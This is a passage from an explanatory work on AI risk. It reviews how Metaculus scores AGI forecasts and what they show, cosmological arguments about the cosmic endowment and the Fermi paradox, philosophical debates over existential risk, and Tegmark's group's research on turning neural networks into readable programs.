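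Forecasters answer a yes-or-no question with a probability between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent, and a question about a date by spreading probability over a range of dates. The site publishes a *community prediction*, the median of all the forecasts with extra weight on recent ones, which a few extreme forecasts barely affect.

The scores all derive from the logarithm of *p*, the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred:

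score = ln(*p*)

On the log score, a forecaster who was certain and right gets 0, and everyone else gets a negative number. If Ana puts the chance of an event at 80 per cent and Ben puts it at 60 per cent, Ana's "peer score" on Metaculus is her log score minus Ben's, multiplied by 100.

- If the event happens, Ana gets ln(0.8) = −0.22 and Ben gets ln(0.6) = −0.51. Ana gains 29 points and Ben loses 29.
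- If it does not happen, Ana gets ln(0.2) = −1.61 and Ben gets ln(0.4) = −0.92. Ana loses 69 points and Ben gains 69.

Over many such questions, Ana will beat Ben only if the events happen more than about 71 per cent of the time. Overconfident forecasts lose heavily under this rule. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows that forecasters get the best score on average by entering what they believe. With more than two forecasters, the site compares each one with the average of the others. For dates, *p* is the height of the forecaster's probability curve on the day the event happened.

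### Two questions about AGI

People who quote Metaculus on AGI usually mean one of two questions from 2020. The older one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). "Anthony" is Aguirre's username. A single AI system has to do four things that he thought a typical college-educated person could do easily:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges converse with a program and a person and try to tell them apart;
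- score at least 90 per cent on a Winograd test, which consists of sentences where the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to;
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages;
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

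The system must also be unified enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, so a bundle of four specialised programs would not qualify. An earlier wording, preserved in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, a condition that the 2026 version omits.

The second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), is harder. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves the wording from March 2026. The system must:

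- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it;
- assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, if someone gives it a suitable robot body;
- average at least 90 per cent on a large set of exam questions by Hendrycks and colleagues, covering many subjects;
- solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

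A public demonstration or a credible statement from the developers would settle either question. If people disagree about the weak question, its author and two AI experts he chooses vote. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question on a play-money prediction market, describes a similar committee.

Neither question uses the definition of AGI that Aguirre adopted in 2025, which includes autonomy. A system could assemble the Ferrari and pass every exam without much autonomy.

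### Why the dates moved

Tegmark and Omohundro cited the two medians in their September 2023 proposal for provably safe AI. The later values below come from dated copies of the Metaculus site.

| Date of the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| August 2025 | – | July 2032 |
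| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Neither question had resolved by the last of these dates, when each had about 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters. The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. In the latest copy, Metaculus puts the middle half of the probability for the general AI question between March 2028 and October 2036.

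Some of the movement in the median comes from time passing without the event, which can push the date back by a year even without evidence that AI progress has slowed. In July 2025, Metaculus showed a 25 per cent chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 28 December 2025, a 50 per cent chance by May 2027 and a 75 per cent chance by May 2030. It had not arrived by the end of December. A forecaster who had learned nothing else should then have discarded the first quarter of the probability and rescaled the rest. The new median would be the date at which the old curve reached 62.5 per cent, probably some time in 2028. In June 2026, the Metaculus median was 23 June 2028.

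This does not explain why the harder question's median slipped by more than three years between February and October 2025. Most of the slip probably came before OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people on its release on 7 August, because Metaculus already showed a median of July 2032 two days later. Forecasters may have been correcting an earlier overreaction, or different people may have been forecasting, but we can't determine which from the medians alone.

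In 2026 both medians moved earlier again, this time for a more obvious reason, as AI had improved faster than almost anyone expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his own forecasts as well as other people's. In August 2025 he had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, would be 32 per cent at the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. The best score reached 94 per cent in September 2026. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

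### How good the forecasts are

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. In 2023 Metaculus reported a score of 0.207 for its AI questions and rejected a critic's description of this as "near chance". The score was a little better than chance, about what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get by answering only 71 or 29 per cent.

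Metaculus does better on other subjects than on AI. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives a score of 0.126 for the whole platform, and a reader later found 0.092. These figures are not strictly comparable, since some subjects have easier questions. AI forecasts made long in advance were worse. In one small sample of 13 AI questions, community predictions from a year before resolution scored 0.254, slightly worse than a coin toss. A separate Metaculus forecast of the same questions, which gave more weight to people with good track records, scored 0.107. People who quote the site on AGI usually quote the community median.

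Whether the crowd tends to overestimate or underestimate AI progress is unclear. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that forecasters had been too confident and that developments had surprised them in both directions. More recent errors by other forecasters have mostly been underestimates. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well elsewhere keep underestimating it. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems that year. That September, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. These errors are not independent, though, because one unexpected jump in ability can make many forecasts wrong at once.

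Metaculus also runs contests between AI systems and people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had won by 20 points. In 2026 they still took the top four places in the individual ranking, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten.

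*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August a bot was in first place in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to both people and bots, and that bots held five of the top ten places. The Economist's account of the contest, which appeared in Croatian as Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), declared the following month that AI had beaten people at forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that 86 per cent of the winning bots in autumn 2025 combined several forecasts, which is also Metaculus's own method.

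Machines can now forecast about as well as skilled people, and much more cheaply. This does not yet help much with forecasting AGI, since Alexander includes AI forecasters among those who underestimated AI.

### Are the questions measuring the right thing?

The weak question shows how resolution criteria can become badly outdated. The Loebner Prize stopped running after 2019, and a separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as ambiguous in March 2025. According to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thought in February 2026 that AI had met every criterion except the Atari game. Not everyone would agree that it had met the Turing test criterion. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called this the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one with an opponent trying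 to make the machine fail.

If Mollick is right, the date now depends largely on when somebody gets a general-purpose model to explore 24 rooms of an old video game and announces the result. Few developers have a reason to do this. The date would be of little use to a government that wanted to know when AI might escape human control or replace most office workers.

Forecasts based on other definitions give very different dates. LEAP, a panel of experts and proven forecasters, requires AI to outperform the top 10 per cent of specialists on 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's median forecast in June 2026 was 2050. That is about twenty years later than Metaculus' date for general AI. Both the definition and the choice of forecasters must contribute to the gap, but nobody can say how much each does.

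Still, a dated definition is better than none. Lee contrasts LEAP with the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicts "AGI 2027" without saying what would count as AGI, so nobody will be able to judge whether the prediction was right. On Metaculus, readers can at least see that the criteria are odd and discount the date.

### Who forecasts, and why they would bother

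Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to forecast it. Pooling forecasts cancels out errors only if they point in different directions, as the site acknowledges. The best reply is that more carefully selected groups have not done better on AI lately. Todd found that superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had, and that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Enthusiasts' bias may happen to make their forecasts more accurate for now, but that luck is no reason to trust their dates.

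The lack of feedback is a bigger problem. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole period until a question's scheduled closing date, and counts zero for any time left after an early resolution. The weak question is scheduled to close on 1 January 2200. If AI met the criteria in September 2027, forecasters would earn points for less than 8 of the 180 years. On one of the site's scales, the score for a perfect forecast would fall from 183 points to about 8. The scoring therefore gives people almost no reason to forecast carefully, though they might do so out of curiosity or pride.

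Questions that resolve within a year or two can show whether the same people understand AI. However, Metaculus warned in the 2023 analysis that knowing about topics like access to hardware may be necessary but not sufficient for predicting AGI.

The incentive is even worse for forecasts of catastrophe. Metaculus users put the chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI at 1 per cent, far below Tegmark's 90 per cent for the separate danger of losing control. But nobody would survive to receive points for correctly predicting extinction, so a forecaster who wants a good score should enter a number near zero whatever they believe. For this reason, and because only 168 people had answered, the 1 per cent estimate is poor evidence against Tegmark.

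### Aguirre's two roles

Aguirre co-founded the platform, wrote the question on weakly general AI and would help to settle any dispute about it. He also runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and an early forecast date makes that campaign look more urgent. Metaculus mentions his role at the institute on its website, but readers who see the median forecast in an article or a paper may not know of the connection.

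There is no sign that he has biased the forecasts. A formula calculates the median from the forecasts of well over a thousand people, and he published the criteria three years before the institute first called for a pause. The median for general AI also moved to a later date during 2025, when he was publishing his case for prohibiting AGI and the institute was collecting signatures for its ban on superintelligence. Still, the conflict of interest would be easy to remove by letting people with no stake in the campaign appoint the panel that rules on disputes.

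People other than campaigners also use Metaculus. Rees and Pinker used one of its questions to settle their bet, and Virginia's health department worked with it on a forecasting tournament during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its AI forecasts have probably influenced donors and researchers more than governments. Alexander writes that it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously, but easy to persuade effective altruists, who are heavily involved in AI safety.

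## Arguments from cosmology about what is at stake

Forecasts and Compton constants concern how likely a catastrophe is, but how much a given probability should worry people also depends on what they would lose. Cosmologists can draw on their own subject to describe that loss. If humanity's descendants could settle other galaxies, extinction this century would mean losing far more than the eight billion lives now on Earth. Writers on existential risk use the term *cosmic endowment* for the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle reach and use.

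### How much is within reach

The expansion of space is accelerating. Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 neighbouring galaxies together, but everything further out is receding, and light that leaves the Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that the furthest galaxies this light can reach are now 16.5 billion light years away. We can observe regions that are now up to 46.4 billion light years away, because their light set out when they were much closer. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the reachable share of the observable universe is (16.5/46.4)³, or about 4.5 per cent.

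About 20 billion galaxies remain within reach, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. *A Map of the Universe* separately estimates about 2 × 10²¹ stars. Roughly three galaxies a year become permanently unreachable.

These figures are upper limits because they assume travel at the speed of light. A ship travelling at a fraction *F* of that speed gets only *F* times as far and can reach only *F*³ times as many galaxies, which is an eighth as many at half the speed of light and a thousandth as many at a tenth. The figures also assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Since 2024 a large survey of galaxies has found hints that it is weakening. Ord explains that if the expansion eventually stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies people could reach, though other civilisations might have got there first or the matter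 might have decayed.

The stars in the reachable region give off about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, some 10³³ times as much power as humanity now uses. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, so starlight is a small part of the energy there. Tegmark's *Our Next Billion Years*, an extract from his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, describes more efficient ways to get energy from matter. Matter that falls towards a fast-spinning black hole can release as much as 42 per cent of its mass as energy, about 500 times the yield from fusion in the Sun. But 98 per cent of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas that may be too thin to use.

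Tegmark thinks superintelligence would make the journey fairly easy. A small robotic probe would land in another solar system, build an antenna, receive instructions from home and then build lasers to launch more probes. If each hop of ten light years takes 20 years and the building takes another ten, settlement spreads at a third of the speed of light. If the probes also averaged that speed between galaxies, they could reach about one in 27 of Ord's 20 billion galaxies, or some 740 million. People could follow as data, and machines would assemble them on arrival. All this requires humans to have succeeded in giving the AI this goal, so Tegmark's account treats superintelligence as the main way to claim the endowment but also as a way to lose it.

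Rees expects machines, rather than people, to make space voyages that last far longer than a human life. He has argued in *On the Future* and elsewhere that such voyages suit electronic minds, which need no air and may be close to immortal, and that people should mostly stay at home and look after the Earth. Whether a galaxy full of machines but without humans would be a failure depends largely on whether the machines have any experiences, which we cannot learn from cosmology.

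### Ten trillion lives a second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives these resources could support. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around our own, because a larger region is more likely to be partly occupied by someone else already.

1. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars.
2. A computer built around one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second.
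3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds and the whole supercluster 10³⁸.
4. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second.

For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom also calculated the loss assuming ten billion biological humans around each star. It comes to more than ten trillion lives for every second of delay.

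Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. If the supercluster stays usable for a billion years, a year's delay wastes a billionth of its value, whereas extinction wastes all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth 1 per cent of a billion years, or ten million years of delay. Galaxies last longer than a billion years, so Bostrom wrote "over 10 million". Ord's figures support the same conclusion, because a year's delay loses only three galaxies out of 20 billion.

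Bostrom reduced the utilitarian's duty to "Minimize existential risk!" He favoured building superintelligence soon only to lower the total risk, so *Astronomical Waste* implies that people should wait if haste raises that risk.

### Where is everybody?

All this is available to humanity only if no other civilisation has already taken it. Enrico Fermi, who had joked about igniting the atmosphere in 1945, asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, "Where are they?" The galaxy is so old and has so many stars that, even if intelligent life had only a small chance of arising at each one, we should be able to see other civilisations. The lack of any sign of them is called the Fermi paradox.

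Astronomers usually approach it through the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy:

*N* = *R*\* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*꜀ × *L*

*R*\* is the number of stars that form each year, *f*ₚ is the fraction of stars with planets, and *n*ₑ is the number of habitable planets around each star that has planets. Life begins on a fraction *f*ₗ of habitable planets, intelligence evolves on a fraction *f*ᵢ of the planets with life, and a fraction *f*꜀ of intelligent species become detectable, for *L* years on average.

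People normally estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying together a best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, use a simplified example to show why this misleads. Suppose the chance of a civilisation at any star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which gives a chance of one in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we should then expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

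But nobody knows that the factors are 0.1. When Sandberg and his colleagues drew each one at random from its range, the galaxy came out empty 21.45 per cent of the time. The average was still 100 civilisations because a few draws gave thousands, but two or three factors near zero were enough to leave almost none. In half of all draws, the expected number was below about nine.

The real factors are far more uncertain than this. Sandberg and colleagues think *f*ₗ alone could be uncertain by 200 orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how life begins. Before accounting for the silence, they put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52 per cent, and in the observable universe at 38 per cent. Accounting for it raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 per cent and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent. The low ends apply if the only evidence is a failed search for signals from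 about a thousand stars, and the high ends if civilisations tend to spread and would have reached us by now.

The ranges reflect the judgement of three people, and a better understanding of the origin of life could overturn them. But Sandberg and his colleagues also recombined other scientists' published guesses for each factor, and got a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. These chances are high enough that seeing no sign of other civilisations should not be very surprising.

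### AI as the Great Filter

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, argues that the absence of visible alien civilisations may be a warning about our own future. He lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across the universe, including the first reproducing molecules, complex cells, sex, tool-using animals and our present stage. Since no one seems to have completed all nine, at least one step must be extremely improbable, and this improbability is the filter. We have been lucky if that step is behind us, but we will probably fail too if it is still ahead. Hanson therefore regards signs of extraterrestrial life as likely bad news, because the easier the early steps turn out to be, the more of the filter must lie in our future.

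Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, suggests in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that AI is the great filter. He expects superintelligence within decades, whereas self-sufficient settlements on other planets may take centuries, so a civilisation faces the danger while all its members still live on one planet. He multiplies the astronomical factors in the Drake equation to get about 0.1 and adopts an optimistic 0.1 for the biological and technical ones. This gives *N* ≈ 0.01*L*, where *N* is the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy and *L* is the number of years each stays detectable. If AI ends civilisations 100 to 200 years after they become detectable, the galaxy contains only one or two at a time.

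Garrett's calculation works, but it is weak evidence for the theory. He notes that biologists' values for those factors are many orders of magnitude lower than 0.1, and with their values we would detect no signals however long civilisations lasted. His estimate that civilisations last 100 to 200 years comes from comparing the progress of AI and space travel on Earth alone.

A more serious objection is that an AI able to destroy its makers should itself be visible. Hanson made the point in passing, and *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) develops it. Instrumental convergence would lead such an AI to seek the resources of other stars as well as those of its makers. If many civilisations had built such machines, we would see the results or would not exist. Garrett himself says that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy.

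He can avoid this problem only with his other scenario, in which AI-controlled weapons set off a nuclear war that destroys the machines along with everyone else. That does not require superintelligence, but it has to happen to almost every civilisation. Sandberg and his colleagues point out that a mechanism that destroyed only 99 per cent of civilisations would do little to explain the silence. Dougan (2026), in *The Great Filter hypothesis*, proposes instead that civilisations die out through falling populations and that their machines, being only tools, then stop. This explains why we see no machines, but in this scenario the machines do not cause the extinction. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether every civilisation would keep its machines at home, since one with autonomous industry would have good reasons to send out at least some inconspicuous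 probes.

Katja Grace, who later surveyed AI researchers about timelines, argued in *SIA says AI is no big threat* that an AI from Earth is unlikely to take over the reachable universe. For that to happen, we must be the first civilisation in our region to get this far, and the whole Great Filter must lie behind us. The self-indication assumption (SIA), a disputed principle, favours theories on which more observers are in our position. It counts against a filter entirely in the past, which would leave very few civilisations at our stage, and therefore against an expanding AI. By the same reasoning, humans are unlikely to settle the universe peacefully.

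None of this shows that AI is safe. If life hardly ever begins, no one else has built a superintelligence, and the empty sky contains no information about what happens to those who do. Sandberg and his colleagues found that the empty sky should mostly change our estimate of how often life starts. Their median estimate of how long civilisations last fell by at most a factor of two.

### If nobody else is there

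Sandberg and his colleagues summarise Tegmark's own argument that we are probably alone. Tegmark reasons that we know so little about the distance between civilisations that every order of magnitude is equally likely. The radius of our galaxy is about 10²¹ metres and that of the observable universe about 10²⁷. If there is nobody else in the galaxy, only six orders of magnitude would place our nearest neighbour inside the observable universe, while an unlimited number would place it outside. This conclusion follows almost automatically from assuming an unlimited range, so the finite ranges in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* are a better basis for it.

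He infers from this that humans have a special responsibility. In his view, beauty and meaning exist only in the minds of observers, so a universe that lost its last observers would "go back to sleep" and become meaningless. The end of our civilisation would be a local tragedy if thousands of others exist, but if there are none, people alive now could end the universe's only chance of meaning by mishandling a technology they are about to build.

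The inference is reasonable for anyone who accepts his view of meaning, but that view is philosophical, and his knowledge of cosmology does not make it more likely to be true. The inference also fits poorly with Garrett's warning. If the filter lies ahead, the danger is great, but humanity has less to lose because it was unlikely to get the endowment anyway. If the filter lies behind us, the endowment may be available, but the silent sky is no reason to expect disaster.

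### The moral argument and its premises

The case for putting existential risk above almost everything else has four premises.

1. The future could contain vastly more lives than the present, most of them worth living.
2. It would be a great loss if those lives never came about, although nobody would be there to miss them.
3. People should judge an action by its expected value, the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, however small that probability is.
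4. People today can make a lasting difference to whether this future happens.

Physics supports the claim about numbers, at least as a possibility. In *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, an extract from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts about 10²⁰ stars that ships could reach at 99 per cent of the speed of light. If a tenth of them have a habitable planet, with a billion people on each for a billion years, the total is 10³⁵ lives of a century each. Other civilisations may get there first. *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* combines the self-indication assumption with some unusual decision theories and concludes that they will have taken 95 per cent of the reachable universe by the time we arrive. That would still leave room for about 5 × 10³³ lives, so it hardly changes the argument.

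It is much less certain that the lives would be good. Bostrom argues that a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could easily provide decent conditions. But it might not choose to. Nautilus' *Space colonization and the meaning of life* concedes that if the colonists' lives were bad enough, the universe would be worse than it is now.

Many philosophers reject the idea that failing to create happy people is a loss. In Jan Narveson's well-known version of this view, morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. The view becomes less attractive when applied to the distant future. Almost anything we do changes who meets whom and therefore which children are born, so, as Bostrom notes, hardly any future person would be better or worse off because of our choices. Taken strictly, the view gives us no reason to leave the people of 2200 a habitable climate. But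 the opposite view, that more happy lives are always better, implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Every theory in this area has some implication that most people find absurd.

Expected value reasoning also goes wrong when the numbers are this large. A one in 10²³ chance of securing 10³⁵ lives has an expected value of 10¹² lives, more than a hundred times the number of people alive. Someone who followed this reasoning would let everyone on Earth die for that chance. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes a more moderate rule, which requires people to prefer an option only if it is at least as likely as the alternative to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. Because we are so unsure how much value a vast universe already contains, this rule often agrees with expected value about ordinary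 risks, but it generally does not require anyone to pursue tiny chances of enormous gains.

Few people in the AI debate think the chance of catastrophe is close to one in 10²³. But a donor needs to know the chance that a particular donation or signature prevents it, which may be very small.

### Thorstad's arithmetic

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected-value reasoning for the sake of argument but disputes the calculations. If each century has the same value and the same risk of extinction, *r*, the expected number of centuries still to come is (1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20 per cent, that is 4, and halving the risk for this century alone raises it to 4.5. At 1 per cent, the same change raises it from 99 to 99.5. The gain is half a century in both cases, and even removing this century's risk would add only one century, because later risks remain.

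Bostrom's "single percentage point" is a change in humanity's chances over its whole future. To have even a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep its average risk below about one in two million per century. Anyone who puts this century's risk at 10 per cent must therefore expect it to fall by a factor of roughly 200,000 and stay there.

Expansion through space makes later centuries more valuable, but the speed of light limits how much. The volume of settled space can grow no faster than the cube of time, while a constant risk reduces the odds of survival exponentially. If the *n*th century were worth *n*³ times a basic amount, and the risk stayed at 20 per cent per century, the whole future would be worth about 2,400 times that amount, far less than the value of 10³⁵ lives. Thorstad also questions whether people would fill the available space, since birth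 rates tend to fall as countries get richer.

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay constant. Humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which settlements around many stars could not all die in the same war or pandemic. According to Ord, in about 150 billion years the expansion of the universe will have separated groups of galaxies so completely that no disaster could spread between them. If the risk falls close to zero, most of Bostrom's conclusion still holds. However, distance protects people much less against a hostile superintelligence, which could travel as fast as they can. Those who warn about AI therefore also need to assume that someone permanently solves alignment, or that a friendly superintelligence guards against hostile ones.

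### The people already here

Many people who worry about AI think the danger to people now alive is reason enough to try to prevent a catastrophe, without any appeal to distant galaxies or possible people. Each percentage point of risk that AI kills everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths among the living. Even Ball's offhand figure of 0.01 per cent amounts to 800,000, more than malaria kills in a year.

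Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if no one now alive will benefit from settling space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person on average. In that case, he thought, preventing extinction would be one very important cause among several, in the same range as fighting world poverty, hunger and disease.

The position also gives people a reason to hurry, because advanced technology might save them from dying of old age. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would end all death, which is a very generous assumption, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would justify about 16 months of delay, compared with ten million years on Bostrom's main argument. If Tegmark's 90 per cent were the chance that everyone dies, and waiting would remove the danger, the same calculation would justify a pause of about 120 years. With Ball's figure, it would justify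 about five days.

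## Turning neural networks into readable programs

Tegmark's research group at MIT has tried to change AI itself by replacing neural networks, which nobody can read, with ordinary computer programs that do the same job and people can inspect.

Tegmark called this idea "intelligible intelligence", which was also the title of a talk he gave at a large AI conference in 2018 and of a two-year project that began that July. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Intelligible Intelligence*, the project aimed to turn networks into the simplest possible conventional code, so that people could read it or verification software could analyse it. One intended use was to expose hidden biases in software that recommends whether an offender should get probation.

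The plan is to train a neural network, find out what it has learned, and rewrite that as a formula or program. The second step, *mechanistic interpretability*, means examining the network's internal parts to work out what computation it performs. Researchers have a big advantage over brain scientists here, because they can record every artificial neuron and read every connection.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that replacing a neural network with conventional code need not make the system worse. Networks learn well because a small change in their weights produces a small change in their score, so training can improve them step by step, while a search through possible Python programs has no such guide. But once training has found a good algorithm, they argue, conventional code should run it just as efficiently, and a computer could then prove properties of the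 code. This is plausible for sorting a list, but nobody has shown it for holding a conversation.

### Physics formulas from tables of numbers

The group's first big success was in physics. Its program AI Feynman, named after the physicist Richard Feynman, takes a table of numbers and looks for the formula that produced it. Johannes Kepler did this by hand when he worked out that the orbit of Mars is an ellipse, after four years and about 40 failed attempts. A computer could try every formula in order of length, but there are so many that the search might take longer than the age of the universe.

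*AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) shortens the search for an unknown formula by assuming that it has properties common in physics. Its units must match, it is smooth, and it combines a few elementary functions, often simple polynomials. It may have a symmetry, for example if a force depends on the distance between two objects but not on where they are. It may also be separable, meaning it splits into parts that share no variables. The program trains a neural network on the table to fill the gaps between data points, then uses the network to test for symmetry and separability, each of which reduces the problem to a smaller one.

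Newton's law of gravitation, for example, gives the force between two bodies in terms of nine quantities: their two masses, their six position coordinates and the gravitational constant. AI Feynman recovered it as follows.

1. Matching the units reduced the nine quantities to six ratios, including *a*, one mass divided by the other, and *b*, one *x*-coordinate divided by the other.
2. The network showed that only the differences between the two *y*-coordinates and between the two *z*-coordinates matter. Calling these *g* and *h* left four variables.
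3. The network also showed that the formula is a function of *a* multiplied by a function of everything else, so the program could solve the two parts separately.
4. Turned upside down, the second part was a simple polynomial, (*b* − 1)² + *g*² + *h*².

The answer is *a* divided by that polynomial, which becomes Newton's law when the units are restored. The program needed a million data points and about 100 minutes to find it.

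AI Feynman found all 100 equations that Udrescu and Tegmark took from Feynman's lectures, while Eureqa, the best existing software, found 71. Udrescu and Tegmark had tuned the program on those equations, so a fairer test is the 20 harder ones they chose after finishing it. AI Feynman solved 18 of these and Eureqa three. On a separate set of mostly arbitrary formulas, AI Feynman's success rate fell to 67 per cent, because most lacked the symmetries it exploits. It still beat Eureqa, but the drop shows how much the method depends on nature having compact laws.

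*AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version that copes far better with noisy data and looks for the most accurate formula at each level of complexity. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) notes that such methods still rely on experts to prepare the data, especially to choose the coordinates.

### A map inside a language model

AI Feynman uses a neural network to study data, while Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied neural networks themselves. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, they looked for a map of the world inside Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta.

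They gave the models the names of nearly 40,000 places and recorded the internal activity that each name produced. They then fitted a *linear probe*, a formula that multiplies each recorded number by a fixed amount and adds up the results, to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City. They also fitted probes to predict when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when news headlines were published.

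With the largest model, the probe explained 91 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world that were not in its training data. The figure was 86 per cent for the United States but only 36 per cent for New York, and between 75 and 89 per cent for the dates. More complicated probes did hardly better, which suggests that the models store this information in a simple form.

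However, a model might record only which country a place is in, and the probe could then learn where the countries are from the data used to fit it. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries when fitting the probe. Its errors on those countries more than doubled, though they stayed well below chance. It placed the missing countries in roughly the right direction from the others but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the models had learned a map of their own. They found stronger evidence in single neurons whose activity tracked location or date, although nobody had trained them to do so.

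They conjectured, but did not show, that models use such maps to reason about the world. They also found where a model stores some information but not the steps it follows to use it, so their result is well short of a readable program.

### From a network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built MIPS, short for "mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis", in Tegmark's group and described it in *Opening the AI black box*. MIPS trains a neural network and then converts it into code. Tallinn helped fund the work, as the Foundational Questions Institute had for AI Feynman.

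MIPS works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a memory, stored as a set of numbers, after each item. It first searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly. Many sets of weights can produce identical behaviour, much as physicists can describe one situation in many coordinate systems. MIPS therefore converts the weights to a simple standard form. It then looks for whole numbers or bits encoded in the memory, and finally for the shortest formula that describes how they change.

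Take the addition of two binary numbers. The network reads them one column at a time, starting from the right. Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 states of its memory and found that they fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can stand for two bits, so MIPS tried all 24 ways of labelling them and kept the one that gave the shortest program. One bit turned out to be the digit to write down and the other the carry. Both depend only on how many 1s there are among the column's two digits and the old carry:

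| Number of 1s | Digit written | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

MIPS reduced this table to two lines of Python, `next_a = b ^ c ^ d` and `next_b = b+c+d>1`, where `b` is the old carry and `c` and `d` are the two digits. The program writes 1 if the number of 1s among the three values is odd, and carries 1 if there is more than one. To add 3 (011) and 1 (001), it writes 0 and carries 1 in the first column, does the same in the second, and writes 1 in the third, giving 100, which is 4. Engineers call this method a ripple-carry adder, and MIPS found it without seeing any human code.

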